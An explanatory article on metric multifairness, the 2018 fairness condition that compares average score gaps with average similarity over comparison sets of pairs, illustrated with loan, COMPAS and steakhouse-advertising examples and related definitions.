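# Metric multifairness: requiring that similar subpopulations be treated similarly

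## Before 2018: fairness between groups and fairness between individuals

Metric multifairness is a fairness condition for systems that give people scores, such as the software a bank uses to decide on loans. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018) proposed it in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* as a compromise between two older approaches, and designed it to address specific complaints about both. Group fairness compares averages, for example by requiring a lender to approve men and women at similar rates, or to make mistakes about them at similar rates. Individual fairness requires nearly equal scores for any two applicants who are alike in the respects that matter. Metric multifairness compares average treatment with average similarity over a large family of "comparison sets", which are sets of pairs of people.

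Suppose a bank scores loan applicants. A scoring function f uses each applicant x's features (income, debts, payment history) to compute a number f(x) between −1 and 1. The bank can then decide by lottery, approving x with probability (f(x) + 1)/2. A score of 1 means certain approval, 0 means a 50% chance, and −1 means certain refusal. Fairness between individuals is hard to achieve without such lotteries.

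A loss function represents the bank's goals by assigning a cost to each kind of mistake. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, considered a lender who breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay. Lending to someone who defaults costs that lender 82/18 (about 4.6) times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid. With no other constraint, the lender approves every applicant whose chance of repaying exceeds 82% and refuses the rest.

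The naive safeguard of removing race and sex from the files does little, because other features, such as the language an applicant speaks at home, often predict the removed ones. So researchers turned to conditions on the decisions themselves.

### Comparing groups

Statistical parity holds when the bank approves the same share of applicants in every group. Equalized error rates, which Hardt and colleagues call equalized odds, hold when the bank refuses the same share of applicants who would repay, and approves the same share of those who would default, in every group. Calibration holds when the predicted chances of repayment are accurate in every group. For example, about 80% of the applicants given an 80% chance of repaying do repay in each group.

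Statistical parity is the easiest of these to check, because it doesn't require knowing who would have repaid. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, say this is why many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. But a classifier can satisfy parity while making far more mistakes in one group than in the other. Procaccia and de Raaij (2026), in their Harvard lecture notes *Fairness in Machine Learning*, imagine two groups of four people, each with two qualified members. A classifier that gets everyone right in one group and everyone wrong in the other accepts half of each group, so parity holds.

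Parity can also forbid a perfect decision. Bargh and colleagues describe a hypothetical mortgage lender with 2,000 applicants new to the workforce, of whom 10% repay on time, and 6,000 experienced ones, of whom a third do. A lender with perfect foresight would select exactly the repayers and so break parity. To achieve both parity and equal error rates, this lender has to ignore who will repay. In their example, it preselects 30% of the repayers and 30% of the defaulters in both groups, which is no better than a lottery at picking out repayers.

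Hardt and colleagues used about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003 to measure how much of its maximum profit a lender would keep under each of these rules. A single cutoff for all races kept 99.3%, equalized error rates 80.2%, and statistical parity 69.8%. Equalizing error rates reduces profit this much because the lender has to classify everyone as poorly as the group whose repayment it predicts least accurately, even though it has better information about the majority. Equalizing only the share of repayers who get loans kept 92.8%.

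A system cannot satisfy both equal error rates and calibration when groups have different base rates, the share of each group that repays, unless it predicts perfectly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved this for graded predictions in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. For such predictions, they defined equal error rates to mean that repayers get the same average prediction in both groups, and so do defaulters.

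The reason fits in a few lines. Let p be a group's base rate, a the average predicted chance of repayment among its repayers, and b the average among its defaulters. Calibration makes the average prediction over the whole group equal to p, so

p·a + (1 − p)·b = p, and therefore p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − a).

If a and b are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is also the same, so p must be too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where a = 1 and b = 0 and the division is undefined. Suppose 50% of one group and 80% of another repay, and the average prediction for repayers is 0.8 in both. Calibration then requires the average prediction for defaulters to be 0.2 in the first group and 0.8 in the second.

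The same problem arises even when a bank estimates risk perfectly and applies one cutoff to everyone. Procaccia and de Raaij consider a bank that knows each applicant's exact chance of repaying and lends to anyone above 75%. In one group, the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and in the other, from 50% to 100%. The bank refuses 56% of the people who would have repaid in the first group and 42% in the second.

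American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. According to ProPublica figures reproduced by Procaccia and de Raaij, it labelled 44.9% of black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who did not reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were true. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that an equally reliable label must have unequal error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. In the COMPAS data, those rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If such a label also misses the same share of reoffenders in each group, her formula gives a false alarm rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. Better software could not remove that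 gap unless its predictions were nearly perfect.

### What group averages miss

Another complaint depends less on which of these conditions is chosen. An average over a large group can hide large differences in how its members are treated. Kim and colleagues give the example of a steakhouse whose owners want to keep a group R away. If a tenth of people are vegetarian, both in R and outside it, the owners can show their advertisement to every vegetarian in R and to an arbitrary tenth of the people outside R. Exposure is then 10% in both groups, so statistical parity holds exactly, yet nobody in R who might come for a steak has seen the advertisement.

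Requiring equal error rates would expose this scheme if someone had recorded who would have come, because the steakhouse reaches none of its likely customers in R and about a tenth of those outside. But a similar scheme can exclude a subgroup of R without changing the average for R as a whole. If a bank must approve 80% of the repayers in each group, and a fifth of R's repayers are 60 or older, it can comply by approving all of R's younger repayers and none of the older ones.

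Comparing the meat-eaters in R with the meat-eaters outside it would reveal the steakhouse's scheme. But as Kim and colleagues concede, that choice of comparison is haphazard, since it requires guessing the scheme in advance. Metric multifairness takes the more systematic approach of checking a very large family of subgroups at once, as do multicalibration and subgroup fairness, two other proposals from about the same time.

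Hardt and colleagues found a limit of statistical fairness tests that finer subgroups do not obviously remove. They described two imaginary worlds. In one, the most accurate credit score uses group membership itself, or a stand-in for it such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the most accurate score uses only wealth, which directly affects repayment and happens to differ between the groups. Most people would call the first score profiling but hesitate to say the same of the second. Yet group, score and outcome have the same joint statistics in both worlds, so a test that uses only those three quantities must pass both scores or fail both. Distinguishing the scores requires a judgement about which differences between people matter.

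### Comparing individuals

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, put that judgement at the centre. (The paper came out at a conference in 2012, the year by which the field usually dates it. Toniann Pitassi, Omer Reingold and Richard Zemel are the other authors, and Reingold went on to co-write the 2018 proposal.) They assume a similarity metric d, a function that gives every pair of people a distance. The metric belongs to a task: two people can be alike as borrowers and quite unlike as patients. On the scale that Kim and colleagues later used, d runs from 0, for people who are alike for the task at hand, to 2, for people who are as different as can be. Individual fairness, or metric fairness, is then the condition

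|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′) for every pair x, x′.

Two people's scores may differ by no more than the distance between them, though later versions often allow a small tolerance. The maximum distance is 2 because two scores between −1 and 1 cannot differ by more than that, so a larger distance would not constrain the scores.

Suppose two applicants, Ana and Ben, are at distance 0.2, and the bank gives Ana a score of 0.6, which is an 80% chance of approval. Ben's score must then be between 0.4 and 0.8, which gives him a 70% to 90% chance. A score of 0.1 for Ben would differ from Ana's by 0.5, which is 0.3 more than the rule allows. If the metric had put Ana and Ben at distance 2, the bank could have approved one and refused the other outright.

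American lenders commonly use a credit score of 620 as the cutoff for their best loans. Applicants at 619 and 621 are close on any sensible metric, but a strict cutoff rejects the first (−1) and approves the second (1). Individual fairness instead requires a lottery in which the chance of approval rises gradually around the cutoff.

Many scoring functions satisfy the inequality, including one that gives everybody the same score, which is useless to the bank. So Dwork and colleagues minimize the expected loss over all scoring functions that satisfy the inequality for every pair of people. The expected loss and the constraints are linear in the approval probabilities, so linear programming, a standard method, finds the best solution in time polynomial in the number of people.

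Suppose the bank estimates Ana's chance of repaying at 90% and Ben's at 80%, with the break-even point at 82% as before. Without the fairness condition, it would approve Ana and refuse Ben. At distance 0.2, their chances of approval can differ by at most 10 percentage points. If wrongly refusing a repayer counts as a loss of 1, approving Ana lowers the bank's expected loss by 0.44 and approving Ben raises it by 0.11. The fair solution with the lowest expected loss is therefore to approve Ana for certain and Ben with probability 90%. Now suppose the bank estimates Ben's chance of repaying at 70%, while the metric keeps the two at distance 0.2. Approving Ben then raises the expected loss by 0.67, more than approving Ana lowers it, so the best fair solution is to refuse Ben and approve Ana with probability 10%. The condition limits the gap between their chances of approval but lets the bank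 choose how high those chances are. An awkward result, which the definition does not prevent, is that Ana can lose a loan because the metric places her near a riskier borrower.

Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose the metric, or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. The bank still chooses its own loss function. The same metric of creditworthiness can serve both an advertiser looking for people with good credit and one looking for people with bad credit. The framework also prevents the steakhouse scheme if the metric measures appetite for meat. A meat-eater in R and a meat-eater outside it are then at distance 0, so both must have the same chance of seeing the advertisement.

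Individual fairness does not guarantee group fairness. Dwork and colleagues worked out when it does, using the Earthmover distance to measure how far apart two groups are. This is the smallest average distance that the members of one group would have to move for its distribution to match the other's. When this distance is small, every individually fair classifier comes close to statistical parity between the groups, but when it is large, such a classifier may treat them very differently.

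"Fairness Through Awareness" (2012) uses a loan advertisement to show how treating similar individuals alike can still be unfair to a group. A minority S is a tenth of the population. The metric sorts everybody into a low-credit cluster and a distant high-credit cluster, and the low-credit cluster holds nine tenths of S and an equal number of outsiders. A lender hostile to S sends that cluster an insulting advertisement, which drives off 90% of S but only 10% of everybody else, even though the lender has treated every pair of similar people alike. For such cases the paper suggests imposing statistical parity and requiring similar treatment of similar people only within S and within the rest of the population, which allows some unequal treatment between the two. The 2012 proposal therefore protects groups less than the steakhouse example suggests, and its protection depends heavily on where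 the metric puts people.

### A distance for every pair

All of this assumes that the metric exists, and Dwork and colleagues called justifying its availability "one of the most challenging aspects" of their framework. The inequality covers every pair of people, and N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. In Bargh and colleagues' example, 8,000 mortgage applicants form about 32 million pairs. A panel that spent one minute on each pair would need some 270 working years, and next month's applicants would add more. Machine learning usually assumes a very large or infinite population, for which nobody could even write the metric down.

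A formula for the metric would avoid this labour. For loans, the obvious choice is the difference between two people's credit scores, and Dwork and colleagues list credit scores among the metrics already in use. Kim and colleagues object that the scores may reflect past discrimination, which a metric built on them would then reproduce. A better metric may need judgement from people who know the domain and its history.

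The experts who judge similarity may also know things that are not in the file. For example, an applicant who has just arrived from abroad may have a nearly empty credit record. An expert who has seen her twenty years of punctual payments in another country would place her close to a long-standing good customer. The two have very different features in the bank's data, and no formula based on those features would reproduce the expert's distance. Dwork and colleagues saw an advantage in this, since an auditor can use the metric to check a classifier against information that was not available to it. But it is a serious obstacle to training the classifier, because the distances cannot be computed from the files.

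They left open how many questions to a costly panel would be enough to reconstruct the metric approximately. Hardt and colleagues, citing the difficulty of finding a suitable metric, based their own condition on observed outcomes instead. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), a survey that connects individual fairness with Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency, notes that the people who set the policy have to define the metric, and that this is difficult. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) describes expert judgements for a whole population as rarely realistic, and learning the metric from observed data alone as an ill-posed problem.

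Kim and colleagues assumed that a panel could plausibly provide distances for only a small random sample of pairs. A pair outside the sample could be at any distance, so nobody can guarantee that its scores respect that distance, as the 2012 condition requires, unless the metric comes from a family simple enough to learn from the sample.

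## The 2018 definition: comparing sets of pairs

A random sample of distances is still enough to estimate an average. If a panel has judged 200 random pairs of one man and one woman, the mean of its answers will probably be close to the mean distance over all such pairs. Kim and colleagues therefore moved the fairness requirement from single pairs to averages over sets of pairs. They call a scoring function f metric multifair if every comparison set S in a chosen collection C satisfies

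E_S |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ E_S d(x, x′) + τ.

E_S is the average over random pairs (x, x′) from S, and τ is a small tolerance. The average difference in scores may exceed the average distance by at most τ on every set in the collection.

### Reading the inequality

The left-hand side averages the gaps between individual scores, so it can be large even when two groups have the same average score. Suppose half the men and half the women score 1, and the rest score −1. The mean score is 0 for both sexes, so statistical parity holds. But a random man and a random woman get opposite scores half the time, so the average gap between them is 1. Metric multifairness allows this only if the average distance between men and women is at least 1 − τ.

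The average gap is never smaller than the gap between the two means, so the inequality also limits differences in approval rates. If the average distance between men and women is 0.3 and τ is 0.1, their mean scores can differ by at most 0.4, which is a difference of 20 percentage points in the average chance of approval.

On the right-hand side, the metric appears only as the average distance over each set, so a modest sample of judgements can be enough. The tolerance τ allows for error in estimating that average. The residual of a set is its average score gap minus its average distance, and the definition requires every residual to be at most τ.

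The inequality only limits how much scores may differ, so giving everyone the same score always satisfies it. The same is true of the 2012 rule.

### Sets of pairs, not groups of people

Among a bank's applicants, all pairs of a woman and a man form a comparison set, and so do all pairs of two women. The women alone do not, because a comparison set consists of pairs rather than individuals. A comparison set need not match everyone in one group with everyone in another. For example, it could contain all pairs with equal incomes and different home neighbourhoods.

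Later descriptions of the definition tend to obscure the fact that it can compare people across groups. *Average Individual Fairness* (2019) calls it a form of "average metric fairness" over pre-defined groups. Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, explain it by the average difference between individuals within a subgroup. If comparison sets held only pairs from within one group, the definition would be nearly useless. A bank could give every man a score of 1 and every woman a score of −1, and both sets would pass because scores would not differ within either group. The disparity appears in the set of pairs of one man and one woman, where the average gap is 2.

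A pair can belong to many sets. If Ana is a 34-year-old tenant and Ben is a 61-year-old tenant, the pair belongs to "one woman and one man", "one person under 40 and one over 60" and "two tenants". The inequality must hold on each of these sets separately. So a bank doesn't have to assign each applicant to a single group, and it cannot offset a large residual among tenants by treating homeowners very evenly.

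Kim and colleagues note that their results still hold when pairs can belong partially to a set, with a weight between 0 and 1. A bank that does not record race and can only estimate it could then give a pair a weight of, for example, 0.7 in the relevant set.

### From individual fairness to a weak group rule

Individual fairness implies metric multifairness for every collection C. If no pair's scores differ by more than the pair's distance, then the average difference over any set of pairs is at most the average distance, so the condition holds even when τ is 0. The converse depends on C. If C contains a separate set for each pair, the average over each of those sets is a single pair's value, so the condition becomes the 2012 rule with a tolerance of τ.

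At the opposite extreme, C could contain just the set of all pairs. The bank would then only have to make sure that, on average across all pairs, people's scores differ no more than the people do.

A regulator might start with the legally protected groups and compare each one with every other. If P and Q are two such groups, P × Q is the set of all pairs with the first person from P and the second from Q. A collection of a few such products gives a surprisingly weak rule.

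Suppose P and Q have 100 members each, with 80 qualified people in P and 20 in Q. The distance is 0 between two equally qualified people and 1.2 between a qualified and an unqualified person. The bank ignores qualifications and gives everyone in P a score of 0.4 and everyone in Q a score of −0.4. Members of P then have a 70% chance of approval, and members of Q a 30% chance.

Of the 10,000 pairs in P × Q, 6,800 contain one qualified and one unqualified person, so the average distance is 0.68 × 1.2 = 0.816. The score gap is 0.8 in every pair, so the bank passes even with zero tolerance. Yet an unqualified member of P has more than twice the chance of a qualified member of Q.

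Splitting P × Q by qualification reveals how the bank gets away with it:

| Pairs | Share of P × Q | Average score gap | Average distance | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified P with qualified Q | 16% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Unqualified P with unqualified Q | 16% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Qualified P with unqualified Q | 64% | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Unqualified P with qualified Q | 4% | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
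| All of P × Q | 100% | 0.8 | 0.816 | −0.016 |

The residual of a set is the weighted average of the residuals of its parts. The bank has a large excess on 32% of the pairs, and the slack on the other 68% is just enough to offset it. The bank fails if the collection also includes "qualified P with qualified Q", because the average gap on that set is 0.8 and the average distance is 0. Splitting a set in this way never makes the rule weaker, because the whole satisfies the inequality whenever all four parts do.

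Adding "unqualified P with qualified Q" would not have helped, even though the unqualified person is ahead in those pairs. The inequality limits only the size of the gap, and at distance 1.2 it permits a gap of 0.8 in either direction. Like the 2012 rule, the definition includes no notion of merit. The bank violates it only in comparisons between equally qualified people.

The bank could instead give every qualified person a score of 0.6 and every unqualified person −0.6, which would satisfy individual fairness on every pair. A qualified member of Q would then have an 80% chance of approval, up from 30% under the unfair scheme. An auditor who looked only at approval rates by group would barely notice the change, because the rate would fall from 70% to 68% in P and rise from 30% to 32% in Q.

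### Choosing the collection

The extra set in this example was easy to find because qualification was the only feature. With real applicants, nobody knows in advance which splits will matter, so the natural solution is to include very many of them.

The collection cannot include every possible set of pairs. The 8,000 mortgage applicants of the previous section form 64 million ordered pairs, which gives 2 to the power of 64 million possible sets. An arbitrary set also has no description shorter than a list of its members. And because the collection would include each single pair as a set, the definition would again require individual fairness, which needs the whole metric.

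Kim and colleagues instead define C as all the comparison sets that programs of a certain simplicity can pick out. Each program takes the files of two people and outputs whether the pair belongs to the set. Their examples include conjunctions of a few features, such as "the first applicant is a woman, the second is a man, and both rent their homes", and short decision trees, which apply a few yes-or-no tests in turn, each chosen according to the earlier results.

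Such a collection is large but manageable. If a file has 20 yes-or-no features, a pair of files has 40, and about 1.5 million different conjunctions use at most four of them. With no limit on length, there are about 12 billion billion. The second figure uses a count from *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025), where a conjunction can require a feature, forbid it or leave it out, so n features give at most 3ⁿ conjunctions. The number of similarity judgements that a learner needs depends on the logarithm of the number of sets, and that logarithm grows only in proportion to n.

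The 2018 proposal takes its name from this limit. In the title *Fairness Through Awareness*, "awareness" refers to the metric, because a classifier can treat similar people similarly only if somebody knows who is similar to whom. "Computationally-bounded awareness" is knowledge only of average similarity over sets that a program within the chosen bound can identify. Relaxing the bound strengthens the guarantee. If C contained every set that a program of reasonable size could pick out, metric multifairness would protect every group that anybody could identify efficiently, but training a classifier under such a rule would generally be infeasible. Kim (2020) also used a computational bound in his thesis, *A complexity-theoretic perspective on fairness*, to define which groups multicalibration should cover.

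The argument for a computational bound is that systematic discrimination usually follows a rule. The steakhouse's owners, or a bank that wants to avoid some neighbourhood, must be able to recognise the people they mean to exclude. If a short rule on the recorded features can identify those people, the same rule can define a comparison set. The argument is weaker for unintended harm, because a complicated classifier can mistreat people whom no short rule describes, and a collection of short rules may well miss that mistreatment.

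The recorded features also limit C, because no program can pick out newcomers who paid punctually abroad if their files do not mention it. But if C contains the set that pairs applicants who have nearly empty credit records with long-standing good customers, the panel's judgements, which reflect what it knows about these newcomers, will still lower the average distance on that set. The bank will then have to bring the two groups' scores closer together.

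Deciding how finely to divide the population is harder. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) objects that subgroup fairness leaves it unclear when to stop intersecting groups. It points out that a typical survey might distinguish 6 religions, 7 races, 20 countries of origin and 3 sexual orientations, which make 2,520 combinations. One answer is to protect only the groups that an algorithm can efficiently identify. Gohar and Cheng relay the objection that this limit is arbitrary and risks repeating the gerrymandering that such rules should prevent, in which a convenient choice of groups hides unfairness.

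The objection has force. With a limit of four conditions, C can include the comparison of women over 60 with men over 60, but not the same comparison restricted to people with foreign degrees, which takes six conditions. The two extra conditions don't make unfairness to women over 60 with foreign degrees more acceptable. Still, a list that a regulator draws up by hand is no less arbitrary and far shorter, and the limit on conditions can be raised as more judgements come in.

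Kim and colleagues also gave little guidance on where to set it. One NeurIPS reviewer of their paper asked for explicit examples of collections and of the guarantees they would imply, and another wanted realistic examples of the approach in use.

Rothblum and Yona (2018) avoided the choice in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*. They require individual fairness for all but a small fraction of random pairs, which protects every sufficiently large group, not just those in a collection fixed beforehand. But their learning algorithm needs the full metric, the assumption Kim and colleagues set out to remove.

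### How large a set must be

Even a simple rule can pick out so few people that a random sample of judgements contains almost none of the relevant pairs. Kim and colleagues therefore require C to be γ-large, meaning that each set in C contains a random pair with probability at least γ.

If P and Q make up the whole population, there are 40,000 ordered pairs. The set "qualified P with qualified Q" contains 1,600 of them, or 4%, so a collection that includes this set can be γ-large only for γ up to 0.04. Out of 5,000 random judgements, about 200 would fall in the set, which is enough for a fair estimate of the average distance. A set with one pair in 10,000 would probably get one judgement or none. In any sizeable population, a set of a single pair is too small, so the γ-large requirement rules out the collection of single-pair sets that would restore individual fairness.

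Working with pairs makes the problem of small groups worse. If two groups each make up 2% of the population, only 0.04% of random pairs have their first member in one group and their second in the other, or two judgements in 5,000. Comparing one of these groups with everybody else is much easier, since almost 2% of pairs qualify, but such a broad comparison has the same weakness as P × Q. A small group may therefore have some protection on average but still be unprotected against a scheme that divides it.

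*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) presents this as a moral difficulty as well as a statistical one. As groups shrink, estimates for them become meaningless. Fairness measures that combine such estimates risk being nonsensical, while measures that lower the standard to get better estimates risk being morally inadequate. The γ requirement lowers the standard abruptly, because a set just above the threshold gets the same tolerance τ as the largest set in C, while a set just below it gets no guarantee of its own. Subgroup fairness lowers the standard gradually by multiplying each group's disparity by the group's share of the population. Gohar and Cheng criticise that weighting because it can leave a small group with little protection even when its members fare very badly.

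Large sets also help when an auditor cannot see the scores. If a bank decides by lottery and approves Ana but refuses Ben, an outsider cannot tell whether they had different chances or only different luck. Kim and colleagues argue that an auditor who observes one decision per person can hope to detect discrimination only over a collection of large sets fixed in advance. For a product such as P × Q, comparing the approval rates of P and Q is often enough to detect a violation. If the rates differ by more than half of the average distance plus τ, the bank must have broken the rule.

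### Who chooses the pairs

Both γ and the averages depend on how often each pair is drawn. In the March 2018 version of their paper, Kim and colleagues draw both members of a pair independently from the population that the bank scores. A group that makes up 5% of the population then supplies both members of only 0.25% of pairs, so a set of pairs from within that group would be too small to qualify at, say, γ = 0.01. A regulator who wanted to protect the group could draw half of the people from it, which would raise the figure to 25%. The panel would then spend far more of its time on this group, which a plain random sample would mostly miss.

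The distribution can also affect whether a classifier passes. In P × Q, 32% of pairs are equally qualified, and the bank passes by 0.016. If equally qualified pairs made up 35% of the distribution, the average distance would be 0.65 × 1.2 = 0.78, and with τ = 0 the same scores would fail. A bank that could choose the distribution could easily comply by favouring pairs of very different people, for whom large score gaps are permissible. So whoever imposes the metric, such as a regulator, should also decide how to draw the pairs, before seeing the bank's scores.

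### Blocking the steakhouse's strategy

The steakhouse shows its advertisement to the vegetarians in group R, who make up a tenth of the group, and to an arbitrary tenth of everybody else. In this example, a score of 1 means that a person sees the advertisement, and a score of −1 means that they do not. The metric assigns distance 0 to two people with the same taste for meat, and distance 2 to a vegetarian and a meat-eater.

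Comparing members of R with non-members is useless here, as with P × Q. A random member and a random non-member are treated differently 18% of the time, so the average score gap is 0.36. They also have different tastes 18% of the time, so the average distance is 0.36. The two averages are equal, so the owners pass.

Adding the set that pairs meat-eaters in R with meat-eaters outside R stops them if τ is below 0.2, because the average gap in that set is 0.2 and the average distance is 0. The tolerance τ therefore has to be small compared with the benefit at stake. When only a tenth of people can expect to see an advertisement, a tolerance that seems small could allow a group to be left out entirely.

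The owners could switch to another feature and advertise only to members of R who live too far away to come. If the files record diet and address, a collection with all conjunctions of a few features would already contain the set that pairs nearby meat-eaters in R with nearby meat-eaters outside it, provided that set is large enough.

The same kind of comparison also exposes two other practices from Dwork and colleagues' catalogue of abuses. In a "self-fulfilling prophecy", a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of a minority to build up a bad record for the group. A set that pairs the minority's qualified candidates with equally qualified candidates from outside it reveals the difference in treatment. In "reverse tokenism", a bank turns down one outstanding applicant from the majority so that it can point to that refusal when a minority applicant complains. One such refusal barely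 changes an average. If the bank in the earlier example moved one of P's 80 qualified members down to −0.4, the average gap between qualified members of P and Q would fall only from 0.8 to 0.79.

All of this depends on the metric. Suppose the regulator measured interest in steak by past visits to steakhouses. If restaurants had kept their advertisements from R for years, its meat-eaters would have fewer recorded visits than meat-eaters elsewhere, and the metric would place the two groups some distance apart. An average distance of 0.2 is enough for the owners' scheme to pass the comparison that was supposed to stop it. A richer collection might not help either. If every meat-eater in R were at distance 0.2 from every meat-eater outside R, the owners could give each meat-eater outside R a 10% chance of seeing the advertisement and each one in R no chance, and no set of such pairs would show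 a violation.

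## What the guarantee gives individuals, and what it lets through

An applicant cares about her own chance of a loan, whereas metric multifairness only limits averages. It still has consequences for individual pairs, because a score gap cannot be negative. If the average gap over a set of pairs is small, large gaps must be rare in that set. Kim and colleagues make this precise in their Proposition 1. Take a set S in C whose average distance is at most ε, and choose any share p between 0 and 1. If f is metric multifair, then for at least a share 1 − p of the pairs in S,

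|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ (ε + τ)/p.

The proof uses Markov's inequality. By definition, the average gap over S is at most ε + τ. If more than a share p of the pairs had gaps above (ε + τ)/p, the average would exceed p × (ε + τ)/p = ε + τ even if every other pair had a gap of 0, which would contradict the bound.

Suppose the average distance is 0.02 and the tolerance is 0.03, so the average gap is at most 0.05. Then, on a scale of width 2, at least 90% of pairs have scores within 0.5 of each other, and at least 75% have scores within 0.2. In the bank's lottery, the chances of approval therefore differ by at most 25 percentage points in at least 90% of pairs, and by at most 10 points in at least 75%. The bound guaranteed for 97.5% of pairs is 2, the full width of the scale, so any two scores satisfy it.

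The tolerance matters more here than the distance. Even if the panel assigned every pair in S a distance of 0, a tolerance of 0.03 would only guarantee that at least 90% of the pairs receive predictions within 0.3 of each other.

The proposition is also weak for sets of mostly dissimilar people. In the earlier comparison of groups P and Q, the average distance was 0.816, so even with zero tolerance the proposition guarantees only that half the pairs have scores within 1.63 of each other. One person in such a pair could have an 80% chance of approval and the other almost none. To protect individuals, C has to contain sets in which most pairs are close.

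### Most pairs, but not every person

Suppose a bank has 2,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 are newcomers with nearly empty credit records and 1,000 are long-standing customers. The set S pairs every newcomer with every customer, and the panel finds an average distance of 0.02 across these pairs. The bank approves all the customers and 975 of the newcomers, and refuses the other 25 outright. The score gap is 2 in the 2.5% of pairs that include a refused newcomer and 0 in the rest, so the average gap is 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.03, the bank passes, because the average gap is no more than the average distance plus the tolerance.

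Each of those 25 newcomers is treated as differently as possible from all 1,000 customers. The inequality on S therefore allows a small share of pairs to include every comparison that matters to a particular person.

The inequality does limit how many people can be in that position. Each of the 1,000 newcomers has an average gap to the 1,000 customers, and the mean of these averages is at most 0.05. By Markov's inequality, at most 100 newcomers can have an average gap of 0.5 or more. A newcomer who knows nothing else about how the bank chooses can therefore expect to be treated much like the customers, but she has no such assurance once the bank has singled her out.

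If all 25 live in one postcode, a set that pairs newcomers from that postcode with the customers would reveal the bank's unequal treatment of them. But this set contains only about 0.6% of all ordered pairs of applicants, so it can belong to C only if the minimum size γ is no higher than that. If the bank picked the 25 at random, even a rich collection would not protect them.

### Pairs that offset one another

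In P × Q, slack on some pairs offset an excess on others. The same offsetting can let a classifier pass while doing the exact reverse of what the metric requires. Suppose half the pairs in a set have distance 0 and half have distance 1. A classifier could give scores 1 apart to the pairs at distance 0 and equal scores to the pairs at distance 1. The average score gap and the average distance are both 0.5, so the classifier passes even with zero tolerance.

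A bank could do this. Suppose half the women and half the men who apply are qualified, and the distance between two people is 0 if they are equally qualified and 1 otherwise. The bank could reward qualifications in women and penalise them in men by giving qualified women and unqualified men a score of 0.5, which is a 75% chance of approval, and everyone else a score of −0.5, which is a 25% chance.

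A woman and a man who are both qualified, or both unqualified, are at distance 0, but their scores differ by 1. A qualified person and an unqualified person of the opposite sex are at distance 1 but get the same score. Across all pairs of one woman and one man, the average score difference equals the average distance, so this comparison doesn't detect the unequal treatment. Comparisons within each sex don't detect it either, because there the score differences equal the distances. The approval rate is also 50% for both sexes.

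As with P × Q, the bank violates metric multifairness if C contains the set of pairs that match a qualified woman with a qualified man. Pairs whose treatment differs by more than their distance can still be offset by pairs whose treatment differs by less, unless a set in C separates them.

### Counting only the excess

In the March 2018 version of their paper, Kim and colleagues described a stricter condition that rules out offsetting, strong metric multifairness. It counts the excess of a pair's score gap over its distance, and counts slack as 0:

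E max(0, |f(x) − f(x′)| − d(x, x′)) ≤ τγ.

The condition averages over random pairs from the whole population and does not depend on a collection, but it limits the average excess to τ within every set that contains at least a share γ of all pairs. If the average excess within such a set were more than τ, the set would contribute more than γ × τ to the overall average, which the condition rules out. The residual also subtracts any slack, so it is no larger than the average excess.

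This protection extends to sets that no simple program could pick out and no regulator has thought of. With τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the average excess over all pairs can be at most 0.001. If half the applicants are women, the bank that penalised qualified men has an average excess of 0.25, far above that limit.

Strong metric multifairness is close to what the ordinary condition would become if C contained every set of size γ or more, because the average excess over the whole population would then be at most the larger of τ and 2γ. If the set of all pairs that have an excess is large enough to belong to C, its average excess is at most τ. If it is too small, it makes up less than a share γ of all pairs, and each pair in it has an excess of at most 2.

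The drawback is that the panel has to make many more judgements. Under the ordinary definition, the bank needs the panel only to estimate average distances. These averages are the same for every scoring function, so one sample of judgements is enough for all of them. An excess depends on both the score gap and the distance for the same pair, so the bank cannot compute it for a pair the panel has not judged.

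If a panel judges 200 pairs from a pool of 8,000 applicants, those pairs involve at most 400 people. A bank that can set each person's score separately could treat those 400 fairly and the other 7,600 arbitrarily, and the sample would show no excess.

Restricting the form of the scoring function helps. If the score has to be a weighted sum of a few dozen recorded features, the bank cannot adjust it for 400 people without changing everyone else's scores too. The March version shows that a bounded number of judgements is enough for such linear rules, though more than ordinary metric multifairness needs. It also shows that when N people can each get any score, about N² judgements are needed, which is no fewer than asking the panel about every pair.

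Noisy judgements are a further problem for the strong definition. Suppose two people are at distance 0.3, but half the panel would answer 0 and the other half 0.6. If the two people's scores differ by 0.3, the true excess is 0. But the measured excess is 0.3 with the first answer and 0 with the second, so it averages 0.15. Errors like these make a fair classifier look unfair however large the sample, whereas under the ordinary definition they cancel out as the sample grows.

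### Fairness for nearly all pairs

Rothblum and Yona limited the number of unfair pairs rather than the average excess. They use the chance of approval h(x), from 0 to 1, as the score, with distances on the same scale. A classifier is approximately metric-fair if

Pr[|h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + s] ≤ α,

where x and x′ are a random pair from the population. (They write γ for the slack s, which has nothing to do with the minimum size γ of a comparison set.) With s = 0.05 and α = 0.01, the chances of approval may differ by more than the distance plus 5 percentage points in at most 1% of pairs. With both parameters at 0, this is individual fairness, apart from pairs that have no chance of being drawn.

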